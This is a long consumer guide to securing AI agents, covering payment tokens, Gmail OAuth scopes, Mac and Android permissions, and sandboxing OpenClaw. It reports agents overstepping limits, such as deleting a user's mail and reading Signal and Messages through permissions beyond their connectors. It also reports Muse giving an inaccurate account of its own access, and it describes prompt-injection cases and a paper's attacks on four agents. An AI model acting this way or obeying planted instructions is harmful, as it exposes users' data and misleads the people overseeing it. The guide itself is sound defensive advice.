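An earlier ChatGPT checkout, from September 2025, used payment tokens from Stripe that were limited to one merchant and one cart total, according to Finextra's *OpenAI and Stripe team on ChatGPT payments*. With that limit, a shop can't charge $400 for headphones the user approved at $100.

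A payment token can't correct an agent's bad choice, so a user who doesn't notice that the agent picked the wrong size will pay for it. Tyagi's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Wallet With Visa, Mastercard, Amex* reports that the approval screen shows any available shipping terms and recurring charges. These are worth reading before agreeing to a free trial. Approval doesn't guarantee that the order went through, so OpenAI advises checking the merchant's confirmation. A shop's fraud system may decline the payment, and some companies, including Amazon, Delta and United, ban purchases by agents, as Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) reports.

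Wallet protects only purchases made through it. If a dot is signed in to a shop that has the user's card on file, it might be able to pay with that card, and Wallet's fingerprint check would not appear. OpenAI says the dot would still ask in the chat, but this is probably a weaker safeguard. Annica Benning had a similar problem when her agent paid with store credit. Users can prevent a dot from using saved cards by deleting them from any shop where it signs in.

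Wallet also launched without spending limits. In June, Visa had said that AI purchases on its network would be subject to limits and approvals (Schisgall, *Visa to Secure Payments for Shoppers on ChatGPT in OpenAI Partnership*). OpenAI plans to let users set rules for amounts, product categories and time periods (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay*). A dot could then make routine purchases without asking each time.

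Spending rules should cap total spending as well as the price of each purchase. With only a $50 cap on each purchase, a confused agent could spend $1,000 in 20 purchases. Adding a $200 monthly cap would keep it from spending that much in a month. Some banks offer virtual cards with their own limits, but Wallet did not accept virtual cards at launch. For now, a user who wants a firm cap could add a card with a low credit limit.

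### How an OAuth grant works

OAuth is the standard behind most "Connect your Gmail" buttons and the access tokens they produce. With Gmail, a typical grant works like this:

1. The user clicks "Connect" in the agent's app, which sends the user's browser to Google with a list of the scopes it wants.
2. The user signs in on Google's own page, so the password and any second factor go only to Google.
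3. Google shows the user what the app is asking to do, and the user agrees.
4. Google sends the browser back to the app with a temporary code.
5. The app's server exchanges the code for an access token. It usually also gets a refresh token, a longer-lasting key that it can use to obtain new access tokens.
6. The app attaches the access token to every request, such as a search for old newsletters. Google checks the token and rejects any request outside its scope.
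7. After about an hour the access token expires, and the app uses the refresh token to get another.

Google runs the check in step 6 on its own servers, so the app's code can't override it, as Nylas' *OAuth scopes for email explained* points out. Because of step 7, the connection can last for years, although each access token is short-lived.

To end the agent's access, the user opens the security page of their Google account, finds "Third-party apps with account access" and removes the agent, according to WTOP News' *Data Doctors* (2026). The password stays the same, and other connected apps keep working. If the agent had seen the password, the user would have to change it and enter the new one on every device.

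### What Gmail's permissions really allow

Google publishes a list of the scopes that an app can request for Gmail. These are the main ones for an agent:

| Scope | Read mail | Write drafts | Send | Permanently delete received mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gmail.metadata | Labels and headers only | No | No | No |
| gmail.readonly | Yes | No | No | No |
| gmail.send | No | No | Yes | No |
| gmail.compose | Drafts only | Yes | Yes | No |
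| gmail.modify | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but it can move mail to the trash |
| mail.google.com | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Two of these scopes allow more than their names suggest. An app might request gmail.compose so that an agent can prepare drafts, but the same token also lets the agent send them. Google has no scope for drafting alone. The name gmail.modify suggests filing and labeling, but the scope also covers reading and sending. An older version of Google's developer documentation described it as "View and modify but not delete your email", without mentioning sending. The current description is "Read, compose, and send emails".

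Only the mail.google.com scope lets an app permanently delete received messages, bypassing the trash. Google tells developers to request it only if their app needs to do that. But Google's *Restricted Scopes* shows that it also covers any use of IMAP, SMTP and POP3, the older protocols that ordinary mail programs use. Someone who connects an agent to Gmail through one of these protocols gives it permission to erase the whole mailbox, even if it only needs to read mail.

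Another scope, gmail.settings.basic, lets an app create filters. A hijacked agent could create one that sends a bank's alerts straight to the trash, and the filter would keep working after the user disconnected the agent. Few everyday tasks require this permission.

Summer Yue only wanted suggestions about what to archive or delete, so the gmail.readonly permission would have been enough. If that had been the agent's only access to her mailbox, Google would have rejected its deletion commands even after compaction dropped her instruction.

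These scopes limit which actions an agent can take, but not which messages it can act on. With gmail.readonly, it can read every message in the mailbox, including those with password-reset links. To let it read only some messages, the user has to put those messages outside the mailbox.

### Giving the agent its own email address

The woman who was choosing a caterer could set up her agent like this:

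1. She opens a new Gmail account for the agent and keeps the password and second factor herself. She doesn't use the new address to recover any other account.
2. She connects the agent to the new mailbox with gmail.readonly, and doesn't connect it to her own.
3. She forwards the messages she wants help with.
4. The agent reads them and writes its suggested replies in the chat.
5. She checks each reply, pastes it into her own email and sends it.

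The agent can draft messages for her address but can't send them from it, because it has no token for her mailbox. If she had instead connected her own mailbox with gmail.compose and told the agent to write only drafts, that instruction would be the one thing stopping it from sending them. A connector that gives the model a drafting tool and no sending tool would be safer, but its protection would still depend on the connector's code and would fail if the agent could get the token, as OpenClaw can without a sandbox.

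The caterer's hidden paragraph would still reach the agent, since forwarding an email usually forwards its white text too. But if she forwards only that email, the agent can't find any competing quotes. If she also forwards the other two quotes for comparison, the agent might include their prices in its draft, and she could notice them before sending it. The agent can't email the prices itself, but it might still leak them through a web browser, if it has one, or through another agent, as happened with Shane Mac's bank balances.

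Some products, such as ChatGPT, may not accept such a narrow permission. With a broader one, the agent could send mail from its own address, and an attacker might get it to pass on anything she had forwarded to it. It still couldn't write to her friends from her address or search her old mail. She can limit what an attacker could get by emptying the agent's mailbox after each job.

She could also share a single calendar with the new Google account, let it see only when she is busy, and stop sharing when the party is over. IMDA recommends dedicated accounts for agents, and Bhargava also wants agents to have their own identities with limited permissions.

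OpenAI suggests that once dots have their own email addresses, users could forward a quote to a dot for comparison or copy the dot into a thread to find a meeting time. Forwarding lets the user choose which messages the dot receives. Copying it into a thread may let everyone else on the thread write to it, and any of them could include instructions in their messages.

The woman gives up a lot of convenience. The agent can't search her old mail, notice an urgent message she hasn't forwarded, or watch her inbox for things like a rise in her internet bill. OpenAI advertises that kind of monitoring as one of the main uses for dots. She also has to do the forwarding and pasting herself, which at 30 seconds per message takes two and a half minutes a day for five messages and 25 minutes for 50. A filter could forward mail from chosen senders automatically, but then she wouldn't check each message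 first. The arrangement suits someone who needs help with a party or a trip much better than someone who wants an agent to run a busy inbox.

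## Setting permissions on the computer and phone

Google can reject a request that an agent's token doesn't allow, but it can't stop a program on the user's Mac from reading an open mail window. The operating system controls that through permissions the user grants in its settings. An agent that runs only in the vendor's cloud doesn't need these permissions. But Muse and ChatGPT also have Mac apps, and OpenClaw runs on the user's machine, so their users have to decide what to let them do.

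### What each permission allows

Apple's *App privacy access settings* describes the permissions on a Mac. The table lists the most important ones for agents and adds Android's notification access.

| Permission | What an agent can do with it |
|---|---|
| Files & Folders | Open files in particular places, such as Documents or Downloads |
| Full Disk Access | Open all files, including stored mail, messages, Safari data and Time Machine backups |
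| Accessibility | Operate other apps by clicking and typing, and read the text in their windows |
| Automation | Send commands to other apps |
| Screen recording | Capture whatever the screen shows |
| Input Monitoring | See what the user types |
| Notification access (Android) | Read notifications from other apps as they arrive, and use buttons in them such as "Reply" |

Full Disk Access lets an app read, change, delete and export files without asking, according to Apple's *If an app asks for Full Disk Access*. This is often far more access than a feature needs. For example, ChatGPT's plugin for Apple's Messages app has to read one database, but the user must grant Full Disk Access to set it up, Fortune (2026) reports. OpenAI says ChatGPT reads messages only when a request requires it. That limit depends on OpenAI's software, because macOS would let the app read everything else on the disk.

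Apple created the accessibility permission for tools such as screen readers, which people with disabilities use to operate a computer. An agent with this permission can work in any app as if it were the user. The German site ifun reports in *macOS 27.3* that Apple renamed the permission "Device Control and Data Access" in macOS 27.

### How an agent can read an app the user never connected

Signal is a messaging app with end-to-end encryption, so only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message. Suppose a woman has an agent on her Android phone and has never connected it to Signal. Her sister writes to her:

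1. The sister's phone encrypts the message and sends it.
2. The woman's phone decrypts it, and Signal gives Android the sister's name and the text to display as a notification.
3. Android makes the notification available to every app with notification access, including the agent's.
4. The agent's app can send the text to the vendor's servers, where the model reads it.

The encryption worked, but its protection had ended by step 2. Revoking a token or removing a connector would not help, because the agent used neither. The woman could turn off the agent's notification access, or set Signal to leave names and text out of its notifications.

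### Reuters's investigation of Muse

Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (November 18, 2026) reports that Muse reminded a Meta employee to answer a Signal message from her sister. She wrote in an internal post that she "definitely did not grant it access to other apps". A colleague replied that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones.

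Her post was one of more than two dozen about unwanted behavior by Muse that Reuters reviewed. Reuters then tried to reproduce the problem with staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI's effects on society. The testers asked Muse to read Signal messages on three kinds of device. The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, which carries the Reuters story, gives these results:

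| Device | Result | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Android phone | Muse read the messages | Notification access |
| Mac | Muse read the messages | Accessibility and screenshots |
| iPhone | The request was unsuccessful | None |

In both successful tests, Muse bypassed its connectors and used permissions from its initial setup. The tests show that Muse can read an app missing from its list of connected apps, but not how often it does so unprompted, since the testers asked it to. The employee received her reminder without asking for it, and the colleague who replied to her had also been surprised by chats about apps he had not connected, but two reports are too few to show how common this is.

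Meta spokesperson Daniel Roberts called the examples "isolated incidents" and said that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions people explicitly grant. Google also pointed out that Android users must deliberately grant notification access. This is consistent with the test results, because a person can tap "Allow" during setup without realizing that "notifications" includes the text of private messages. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, wants apps to have a consistent way to declare themselves off-limits to agents, and wants operating systems to enforce it.

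It is still unclear whether Muse also showed people other users' data. In November, an employee who used Muse for fishing weather and tides received two bank balances with his usual update, $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. He wrote that he had never given Muse a bank account or discussed banking with it, and feared that the figures were someone else's. Meta said that many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations, made up by the model, and that the company had already dealt with them.

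Reuters could not establish whether the balances were real. The exact cents don't prove that they were, because a model can make up $2,722.58 as easily as $2,700. Only Meta can check its records to see where the figures came from. If the balances were real, Muse leaked one customer's finances to another, and no setting on either person's phone would have prevented it. If Muse made them up, it didn't violate anyone's privacy, but its reports about money are unreliable.

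### The dispute over Jason Aten's messages

Jason Aten, a columnist at the business magazine Inc., installed Muse on his iPhone and on a Mac mini he uses to test agents. On September 19, Muse suggested a column idea based on a conversation about the new iPhones that Aten had with his podcast co-host in Apple's Messages app. Muse also mentioned a message from his editor about a Monday deadline. Aten remembered explicitly refusing it access to his messages, according to TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission*.

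When Aten asked how it knew, Muse said that its Mac app could read incoming notifications and that it had no access to his chat history. Aten then found that Muse had been syncing the Mac's Messages database, up to row 187,462, according to Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data*.

Meta denied that Muse had read Aten's messages without permission. NDTV Profit's *Meta Pushes Back On Muse Privacy Claims, Says Message Access Requires Permissions* reports that, according to Meta, a user must first turn on both Full Disk Access in macOS and the Messages connector in Muse. Meta executive David Singleton said that even a bug in Muse could not bypass these protections. Aten replied that Full Disk Access was off and that Muse wasn't in the Mac's list of apps for that permission, according to Centrum.cz's *Metin agent Muse tvrdil, že viděl jen notifikace*.

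An independent test supports Meta's description of how macOS works. In *Muse privacy and trust* (Reece, 2026), the developer Manton Reece describes adding code to his own Mac app to read the Messages database. macOS blocked it. He then tried to reach the database by controlling Terminal, a program for typing commands, because Terminal might have its own Full Disk Access. macOS displayed a permission request, which he thinks Aten would have noticed. But Reece tested his own Mac, so he can't rule out a fault or a forgotten setting on Aten's.

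The row number doesn't prove that Muse copied 187,462 messages, because a sync marker may only record how far a program has got. But if the number matched a real row in the database, some program with access presumably read it. Accessibility combined with screenshots, the method Reuters's testers later saw on a Mac, could have shown Muse the conversation without Full Disk Access, but it would not explain the row number.

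Centrum.cz lists four possibilities: a permission Aten had granted and forgotten, an error in the settings screen, a misreading of the sync data, or a real bug. It concludes that nobody can tell which is correct without a forensic examination or a repeat of the incident.

### Why an agent's own account of its access is not evidence

Both sides agree that Muse's explanation was unreliable. Singleton acknowledged that Muse had described its access inaccurately and had not gotten the information from notifications.

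The model may invent a plausible source for a piece of information unless the harness has recorded the real one in the context window. An agent's claim that it can't see your messages is therefore not proof, and a confession that it can is also weak evidence. Muse's story about notifications sounded like an admission of secret monitoring. Meta says the story was false, although the information did come through notifications in the Android test.

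The permission list in the device's settings is much better evidence because the operating system maintains it, but it isn't perfect. In *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (2026), the Mac developer Michael Tsai describes customers who add an app to the list and then don't see it there. They usually seem to complain that the app can't get access, not that it has access secretly.

A user can also test the agent by asking it to read a harmless new message in an app it shouldn't be able to open. If it quotes the message correctly, it has access. If it says it can't read the message, it may still have access through a route it didn't try.

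### What macOS 27.3 changes

In October, Apple warned that some developers were using Full Disk Access in ways that exposed people's files, mail and messages without those people fully understanding it, and that more autonomous agents would increase the risk. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful* that, for communication apps, this can also expose the people a user writes to. On November 16, Apple introduced new controls in the second test version of macOS 27.3.

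In macOS 27.2, one switch lets an app send email, record the screen and control every other app. macOS 27.3 splits Device Control and Data Access into "Accessibility", for assistive technology, and "System & App Protection Override", for software that automates other apps. With the override permission, a user can let an agent control Mail but not Messages, according to International Business Times Australia's *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents*. For each app the agent may control, the user can choose to always allow access or to be asked every time, according to Mynavi News' *Apple、フルディスクアクセスなどMacの権限設定を細分化 AIエージェント普及で* (2026). An indicator appears in the menu bar while the agent is using this permission to control another app.

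Full Disk Access gets a similar limit. When a user adds an app, the default button is now "Choose Folders". To give the app access to the whole disk, the user has to click a red "OK" button for each type of data and then enter a password. Backup software and assistive tools can be exempt from this procedure.

Apple had not released macOS 27.3 as of December 1, when it issued the third public beta, according to MacRumors' *Third iOS 27.3 and macOS Golden Gate 27.3 Public Betas Now Available* (2026). TecnoAndroid expects the final version later in December (*macOS 27.3 beta 3 pubblica*). Most people don't run test versions, so Reuters was premature in writing that the update effectively closed the route its testers had used on the Mac. The update also won't close that route for everyone who installs it, because permissions that users have already granted stay in force. If someone gave Muse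 control of a Mac in September, Muse will keep that control until they revoke it.

The new limits are also fairly coarse. An agent allowed to control Mail can both read and send messages, and Tsai regrets that folder access has no read-only option. Permission to control a browser is broader, because the agent can use any site where the browser is signed in. A user who blocks Messages but allows Safari may therefore leave the more sensitive app open to the agent.

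Developers disagree about the warnings. Ifun reports that Wojciech Kulik counted nine clicks to grant the override permission and finds the warnings misleading because they mix what the permission allows with what misuse could lead to. For example, they mention personal files, although the permission doesn't directly give access to protected files. His complaint is reasonable for a program that only rearranges windows, but weaker for an agent, which can open those files by operating an app that already has access to them. Tsai (2026) also notes in *System & App Protection Override* that an app can reach some data indirectly by controlling other apps.

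Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, objects that people wanted fewer alerts so that agents could work on a Mac without constant supervision, but Apple added more. He has a point, because an agent that has to ask each time can't finish a job overnight. But he was describing a Mac with no data to protect, whereas most people keep a lot of private data on theirs.

### How phones and Windows compare

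| System | Can an agent reach other apps' content? | How the user can limit it |
|---|---|---|
| macOS 27.2 | Yes, with device control, screen recording or Full Disk Access | Separate switches, but device control covers all apps |
| macOS 27.3 (beta) | Yes, with the same kinds of permission | By app and by folder, with the option to be asked each time |
| iPhone | Muse could not read Signal in Reuters's test | By type of data, such as contacts or photos |
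| Android | Yes, with notification access or accessibility | Turn off each permission for the agent |
| Windows 11 | Usually, because desktop programs run with the user's own rights | Mostly through the agent's own settings |

The iPhone is the most restrictive of these systems. It gives apps no equivalent of Full Disk Access and doesn't let one app operate the others. But these limits don't protect messages that also arrive on a Mac. If the agent reads them there, it can also use them in its phone app.

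On Android, the setting for notification access is usually under "Special app access" and the one for accessibility is under "Accessibility", though the names vary between phones. Accessibility is the more powerful of the two, because it lets an app read the screen and tap buttons. Apple and Google told Reuters they were considering further controls for agents.

Windows has no close equivalent of the Mac's list. Its "AI Components" settings page covers only AI built into Windows (Shivam, 2026, *AI agents take over PCs built for humans, forcing operating system rethink*). OpenClaw and the models it runs don't appear there. As of October, Microsoft was still developing separate accounts for agents, which would start with limited permissions and get only the files the user provides.

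Until then, a Windows user relies largely on the agent's own controls. OpenClaw's Windows setup offers three profiles:

- **Read-only** lets the agent see the screen and information about the device.
- **Standard** also lets it run commands and edit files.
- **Full access** adds the camera, location and control of the browser.

The user can adjust each capability separately, for example by having OpenClaw ask before every screen capture. The name "Read-only" may give a false sense of security, because an agent that can see the screen can read an open Signal conversation without running any commands.

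### Before installing an agent

This order puts the steps that prevent broad access before those that trim it:

1. Choose one task and note what it requires. An agent that compares quotes in its own mailbox needs no permissions on the computer, so there is no reason to install its desktop app.
2. On a Mac, install macOS 27.3 first if Apple has released it. Permissions granted before the update don't get the new limits automatically.
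3. Check which permissions Terminal has if the agent will run commands there. The instructions for macos-messages, a tool that reads the Messages database, tell users to give Full Disk Access to the terminal app itself. An agent working in that terminal could then read the messages too.
4. Refuse every permission during setup, then start the task. If it fails for lack of a permission, grant only that one.
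5. Choose a folder instead of the whole disk, and put copies in it rather than originals. The agent can change or delete anything in the folder.
6. If the agent has to control other apps, select them individually and have the Mac ask each time. Leave out the browser, messaging apps and password manager.
7. On Android, keep notification access and accessibility off for the agent. Hide message text in the notifications of any app that should stay private.
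8. Open the device's settings afterwards and check what is on, because setup may have turned on more than the user remembers.

### If an agent is already installed

1. Open the permission lists and take screenshots before changing anything. On a Mac, they are in System Settings under "Privacy & Security". A dated picture would be useful in a dispute like Aten's.
2. Turn off Full Disk Access and device control for the agent, unless its current task needs them. Then go through screen recording, Input Monitoring, Automation and Files & Folders.
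3. Do the same for Terminal and any other program the agent runs in or can control.
4. Check notification access and accessibility on every Android phone that has the agent's app.
5. Quit the agent's app and reopen it, since some changes take effect only after a restart. Then send a harmless new message to an app it should no longer reach, and ask what the message says. An old message is no good for this test, because the agent may have stored it in memory.
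6. After updating to macOS 27.3, remove any broad permission the agent still needs and grant it again. The Mac should then offer the choice of particular apps or folders.
7. Delete what the agent has already collected, as far as the vendor allows, since turning off a permission doesn't do this.

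## Running the agent on a separate machine or in a sandbox

Permission settings protect a computer only if its owner finds all of them and sets them correctly. Running the agent somewhere that doesn't contain the owner's files is often simpler. Datawhale, which publishes an OpenClaw tutorial, says an agent on someone's main computer could in theory reach the system's password store, the browser's cookies and saved passwords, keys for logging in to servers, and every document and photo. A machine set up only for the agent contains little of this.

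A separate machine protects the files on the user's main computer, but not the user's online accounts. An agent signed in to the user's inbox can delete mail whichever computer it runs on. Summer Yue's agent was running on a Mac mini when it deleted her email.

### Five ways to separate the agent

| Where the agent runs | What it separates | What it shares with the main system | Cost | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
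| Separate user account | Private folders, browser, saved passwords | Operating system, programs, hardware, network | None | Low |
| Container | Files and programs outside the container | Core of the operating system, hardware, any folder the user adds | Usually none | Moderate |
| Virtual machine | A whole operating system | Hardware, usually the network, any folder the user adds | Often none, but it takes up memory and disk space | Moderate |
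| Rented server | Everything in the user's home | Only what the user copies or connects to it | Roughly $5 a month and up | High |
| Spare computer | Hardware, operating system, files | Home network | None for an old one, several hundred dollars for a new one | Low to moderate |

A separate user account for the agent takes a few minutes to create. The operating system stops one ordinary account from opening another's private folders. An administrator can get around this, so the agent's account shouldn't have administrator rights. The agent still runs on the user's laptop, so it stops working whenever the user shuts the laptop.

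A container is a closed-off set of files and programs that runs on an existing operating system. Docker is the best-known tool for making one. Programs in the container can access only the folders the user adds, but they share that system's kernel, the core that controls access to files and hardware. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the kernel may be able to break out. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and Datawhale considers it an order of magnitude harder to escape from.

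IMDA recommends running the agent on a dedicated device or a separate cloud instance. It cautions that containers and virtual machines may not isolate an agent well enough without further safeguards. It gives the shared kernel as the reason, but this applies only to containers.

Some products combine the two. Docker Sandboxes run each agent in a small virtual machine with its own kernel, according to a University of Cambridge guide for developers. Docker shows how to run OpenClaw this way with a few commands, so that the agent can read and write files in only one folder. The example uses a small language model on the user's own computer, so no email goes to a model vendor, but a small model is probably easier to trick than a leading one.

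A rented server stays on all the time and has no connection to anything in the user's home. But it usually has a public internet address, so a mistake in its settings can expose it to anyone. The hosting company could also read its disk. At $10 a month, five years of rental costs as much as a $600 computer.

A spare computer is the easiest strong option for most people. The agent may still be able to reach a shared drive or another computer's shared folders through the home network. Many home routers offer a guest network that keeps the spare computer away from those devices.

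### Why many OpenClaw users bought a Mac mini

The Mac mini is Apple's small desktop computer. *How to Harden OpenClaw Security*, a guide on a personal blog, reports that sales spiked as OpenClaw became popular, but it gives no figure.

A Mac mini suits OpenClaw because it is quiet and uses little power, and OpenClaw has to stay on to answer messages and do scheduled jobs. It can also connect OpenClaw to iMessage, because Apple's Messages app runs on Macs but not on Windows or Linux. Buying a second computer also separates the agent from personal files without requiring the user to know about containers. Someone who doesn't need iMessage can use an old laptop instead, since the harness needs little computing power.

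The owner can easily undo the separation by signing in to the agent's Mac with their usual Apple account. Depending on the settings, iCloud then copies their contacts, photos, messages and saved passwords to that machine. If the agent needs iMessage, it should have its own Apple account.

### What OpenClaw's own sandbox covers

OpenClaw can run its tools in a sandbox, but this is off by default. According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, commands run directly on the machine without approval prompts until the user turns the sandbox on. This is tolerable on a computer with nothing personal on it, but dangerous on a family laptop.

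OpenClaw's *Modes, scope, and backend* lists three sandbox modes: "off", "non-main" and "all". Only "all" covers every session. The "non-main" mode leaves out the agent's main session, which is normally where the owner chats with it. If the agent reads a malicious email there, any command it then runs can access the whole machine.

With the default Docker sandbox, the tools run in a container that has no network access and can't change its own system files. But the gateway, the part of OpenClaw that runs continuously and holds the logins, stays outside. Because the gateway sends messages, a sandboxed agent may still be able to send them. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* says that users can let particular tools run outside the sandbox, and that any folder they add to it is exposed. OpenClaw refuses some risky choices, such as adding folders that usually hold login keys, but it describes the sandbox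 as "not a perfect security boundary".

Anthropic gives similar advice about its programming agent, Claude Code. A sandbox that covers only shell commands isn't enough when the agent works fully unattended, so users can also put the whole agent inside a container or virtual machine.

### Sixteen attacks on four agents

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) tests how well such measures work. It argues that a harness should treat its model as an operating system treats an untrusted user, and enforce limits on the model whatever it tries to do.

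They tested OpenClaw and three other open-source agents. IronClaw is a rewrite of OpenClaw that puts security first, Nanobot is a minimal agent whose core loop has fewer than 6,000 lines of code, and Nvidia's NemoClaw runs an unmodified OpenClaw inside a container. They kept the recommended default settings wherever possible, but turned on Nanobot's sandbox, as its developers advise. They reset each agent's machine before every attack and monitored the operating system to see whether the forbidden effect occurred. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

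| What the attacks tried to do | Attacks | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run commands or code without the user's consent | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Read or change what belongs to other users, skills or the agent's memory | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Reach the agent's program and settings, or secrets on the machine | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Contact people or websites without restriction | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
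| Delete the agent's records | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **Successful attacks** | **16** | **16** | **7** | **7** | **11** |

Four of the attacks did not apply to IronClaw, which lacks some features, and one did not apply to Nanobot.

In the third row, Nanobot's sandbox blocked all five attacks, while IronClaw and NemoClaw each blocked four and missed one because of a small mistake. IronClaw let the agent change its own settings, and NemoClaw let it read out its standing instructions.

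The sandboxes protected data inside them much less. NemoClaw failed every test in the second row. Its container surrounds all of OpenClaw, so the conversations, memory and skills share the same space. All four agents revealed one user's secret to another user, and all four sent messages to outsiders when an attacker told them to.

The totals overstate the danger for someone who uses OpenClaw alone. Eleven of the attacks came from a person whose messages the agent already accepted, and three of those targeted the agent's other users. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* rules out sharing one installation among people who don't trust each other. If the agent has only one user, an outsider would have to send the same requests through an email, a web page or a skill.

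The results also depended on the model. The main tests used Qwen3.5, an open-weight model. With GPT-5.5, only 5 of the 16 attacks on OpenClaw worked, and none of those in the third row did, even without a sandbox. But the researchers had not adapted the wording of the attacks to GPT-5.5, so a determined attacker might do better. GPT-5.5 also still changed the settings on IronClaw.

### Setting up a separate machine

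Singapore's IMDA published a case study on OpenClaw on May 14, 2026, and the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore followed on May 28 with a shorter advisory that includes a list for individuals. IMDA accepts that a personal assistant needs broad access to be useful, but wants people to grant that access deliberately, not by overlooking a default setting. It advises individuals not to use the open-source version of OpenClaw for financial transactions or sensitive personal data.

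These steps combine the Singapore advice with OpenClaw's current documentation:

1. Start with a clean machine. Erase an old computer and reinstall its operating system, or create a new virtual machine or server. Deleting personal files by hand tends to leave cookies and saved passwords behind.
2. Create an administrator account for yourself and an ordinary one for the agent. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, point out that if administrator commands need no password, a hijacked agent could change the users' passwords and keep control of the machine.
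3. Open new accounts for the agent, including its email address, and don't sign in to the machine with your own.
4. Share one folder and put only copies in it. If you use OpenClaw's sandbox, set the mode to "all", and make the folder read-only unless the agent has to write to it. The command `openclaw sandbox explain` shows which limits apply. Treat files that come back like downloads from a stranger, and don't run any programs among them.
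5. Limit outbound connections to the addresses the task requires. OpenClaw's default container allows none. Its sandboxed browser is an exception because it can't work without a network, according to OpenClaw's *Docker backend*.
6. Keep the control port closed to the internet, and let only people you trust message the agent. Most of OpenClaw's chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code and don't process the message.
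7. Install as few skills as possible, and check each one first.
8. Install updates promptly. By late April 2026, the OpenCVE database listed over 400 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, more than ten of them critical, according to IMDA. Pirch and colleagues cite another list with just over 100, five of them critical. Even the lower count is too high to put off updates.
9. Set spending caps with the model vendor and any hosting company. The index in OpenClaw's *Security* has a page on rate limits but none on spending.

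The last step matters because OpenClaw users often pay their model vendor by the token, and the harness resends the accumulated text at every turn. If that text is 200,000 tokens long and the vendor charges $3 per million tokens, each turn costs 60 cents. An agent that gets stuck and takes 500 turns overnight would then cost $300. Discounts for repeated text can reduce this, but a prepaid balance without automatic top-up limits the loss.

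IMDA also recommends using several agents with narrow roles instead of one that can reach everything. On a single OpenClaw installation, this achieves little by default, because any unsandboxed agent with tools can read the other agents' conversations and send them messages. To keep a finance agent apart from a work agent, a user has to change the default settings or, better, install the agents separately.

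### How a control port becomes public

A port is a numbered entry point where a program accepts connections. OpenClaw's control port lets its owner manage the agent from a browser or another device. Anyone who connects to this port with the shared password or token has full control of the agent, including any commands it can run.

On an ordinary computer, OpenClaw accepts connections only from the same machine, but in a container it accepts them from any device that can reach it, according to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*. This makes the container easier to use, but someone who moves OpenClaw into one for safety may unintentionally open its port to other devices. On Linux servers, Docker can also route traffic past the owner's firewall rules, so a port may be open even though the firewall appears to block it.

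OpenClaw requires a login by default and won't start with an open port unless the owner has set up a login. Its audit command, `openclaw security audit`, warns about tokens shorter than 24 characters. A login still protects less than a closed port, because the software that checks logins can have flaws.

Owners can reach the agent from elsewhere without opening the port to the internet. OpenClaw's *Gateway exposure runbook* puts two narrower methods first: an SSH tunnel, which is an encrypted connection to the machine, and Tailscale, a service that joins a person's devices into a private network. Tailscale is probably easier for someone who has never managed a server.

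### What outbound rules can stop

Suppose an agent compares repair quotes that arrive in its own mailbox. It needs to contact its model vendor, its mail provider and perhaps a chat app. If someone plants an instruction to upload the quotes to an unfamiliar website, a rule that lets the agent contact only those three services blocks the upload. But the agent could still send the quotes out by email, as happened with the caterers' prices.

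NemoClaw had the same gap. It blocked the attempt to open an arbitrary web address, but not the unauthorized message. According to Nvidia, its default list of allowed services includes GitHub and Telegram, where anyone can have an account. NemoClaw holds the agent's requests to unlisted services until the user reviews them, and an approval lasts for the session.

Owners can partly close the gap by limiting whom the agent may write to. By default, an OpenClaw agent with the messaging tool can write to other conversations and other chat services, but the owner can restrict it to the current conversation. That setting doesn't limit a separate email tool, which needs its own restriction.

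IMDA prefers a proxy to a simple firewall list. A proxy is a program that passes on the agent's requests, so it can inspect each one, limit how many the agent makes and keep a record. IMDA also wants the rules for outgoing traffic, the logging and the off switch kept in a system that the agent can't change. At home, this means setting the rules on the router, or on the computer that hosts the virtual machine, rather than in the agent's own account.

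Outbound rules work best for narrow jobs. An agent that researches holidays has to open websites its owner can't list in advance, so the owner must either keep approving new sites or allow nearly all of them. In that case, keeping private data off the machine is safer.

### Malicious skills

Users can also install a dangerous program themselves. In early February 2026, the security company Koi found 341 malicious skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace. By February 16 its count had reached 824, IMDA reports. Bitdefender found that about 17% of the skills it analyzed from the first weeks were malicious, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. These figures don't show how many people installed a malicious skill.

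ClawHub then began screening skills with VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, and with its own scanner, ClawScan. Between February and May, Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked:

- Two installed programs that steal data from Macs.
- One carried similar malware and was built to evade the scanners.
- One gave financial advice that steered users to links which earned its publisher a commission.
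- One had agents pool cryptocurrency in a scheme that benefited its operator.

OpenClaw has since deleted all five and banned the accounts behind them. Five is far fewer than 824, but it includes only the skills Unit 42 noticed. Palo Alto Networks, which also owns Koi, sells protection against such threats.

A clean machine would have limited the damage from the first three, because the malware would have found only the agent's own accounts. It would not have prevented the dishonest financial advice. That skill downloaded its recommendations each time it ran, so the publisher could change them after a user had checked the skill. A rule restricting outbound connections could have blocked the download.

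IMDA advises people to choose skills with public source code, a known publisher and recent maintenance, and to avoid any that request permissions beyond their purpose. A weather skill, for example, does not need access to email. Both Mac data stealers that Unit 42 found required an extra installation step from an outside web page. Such a step is a good reason to reject a skill.

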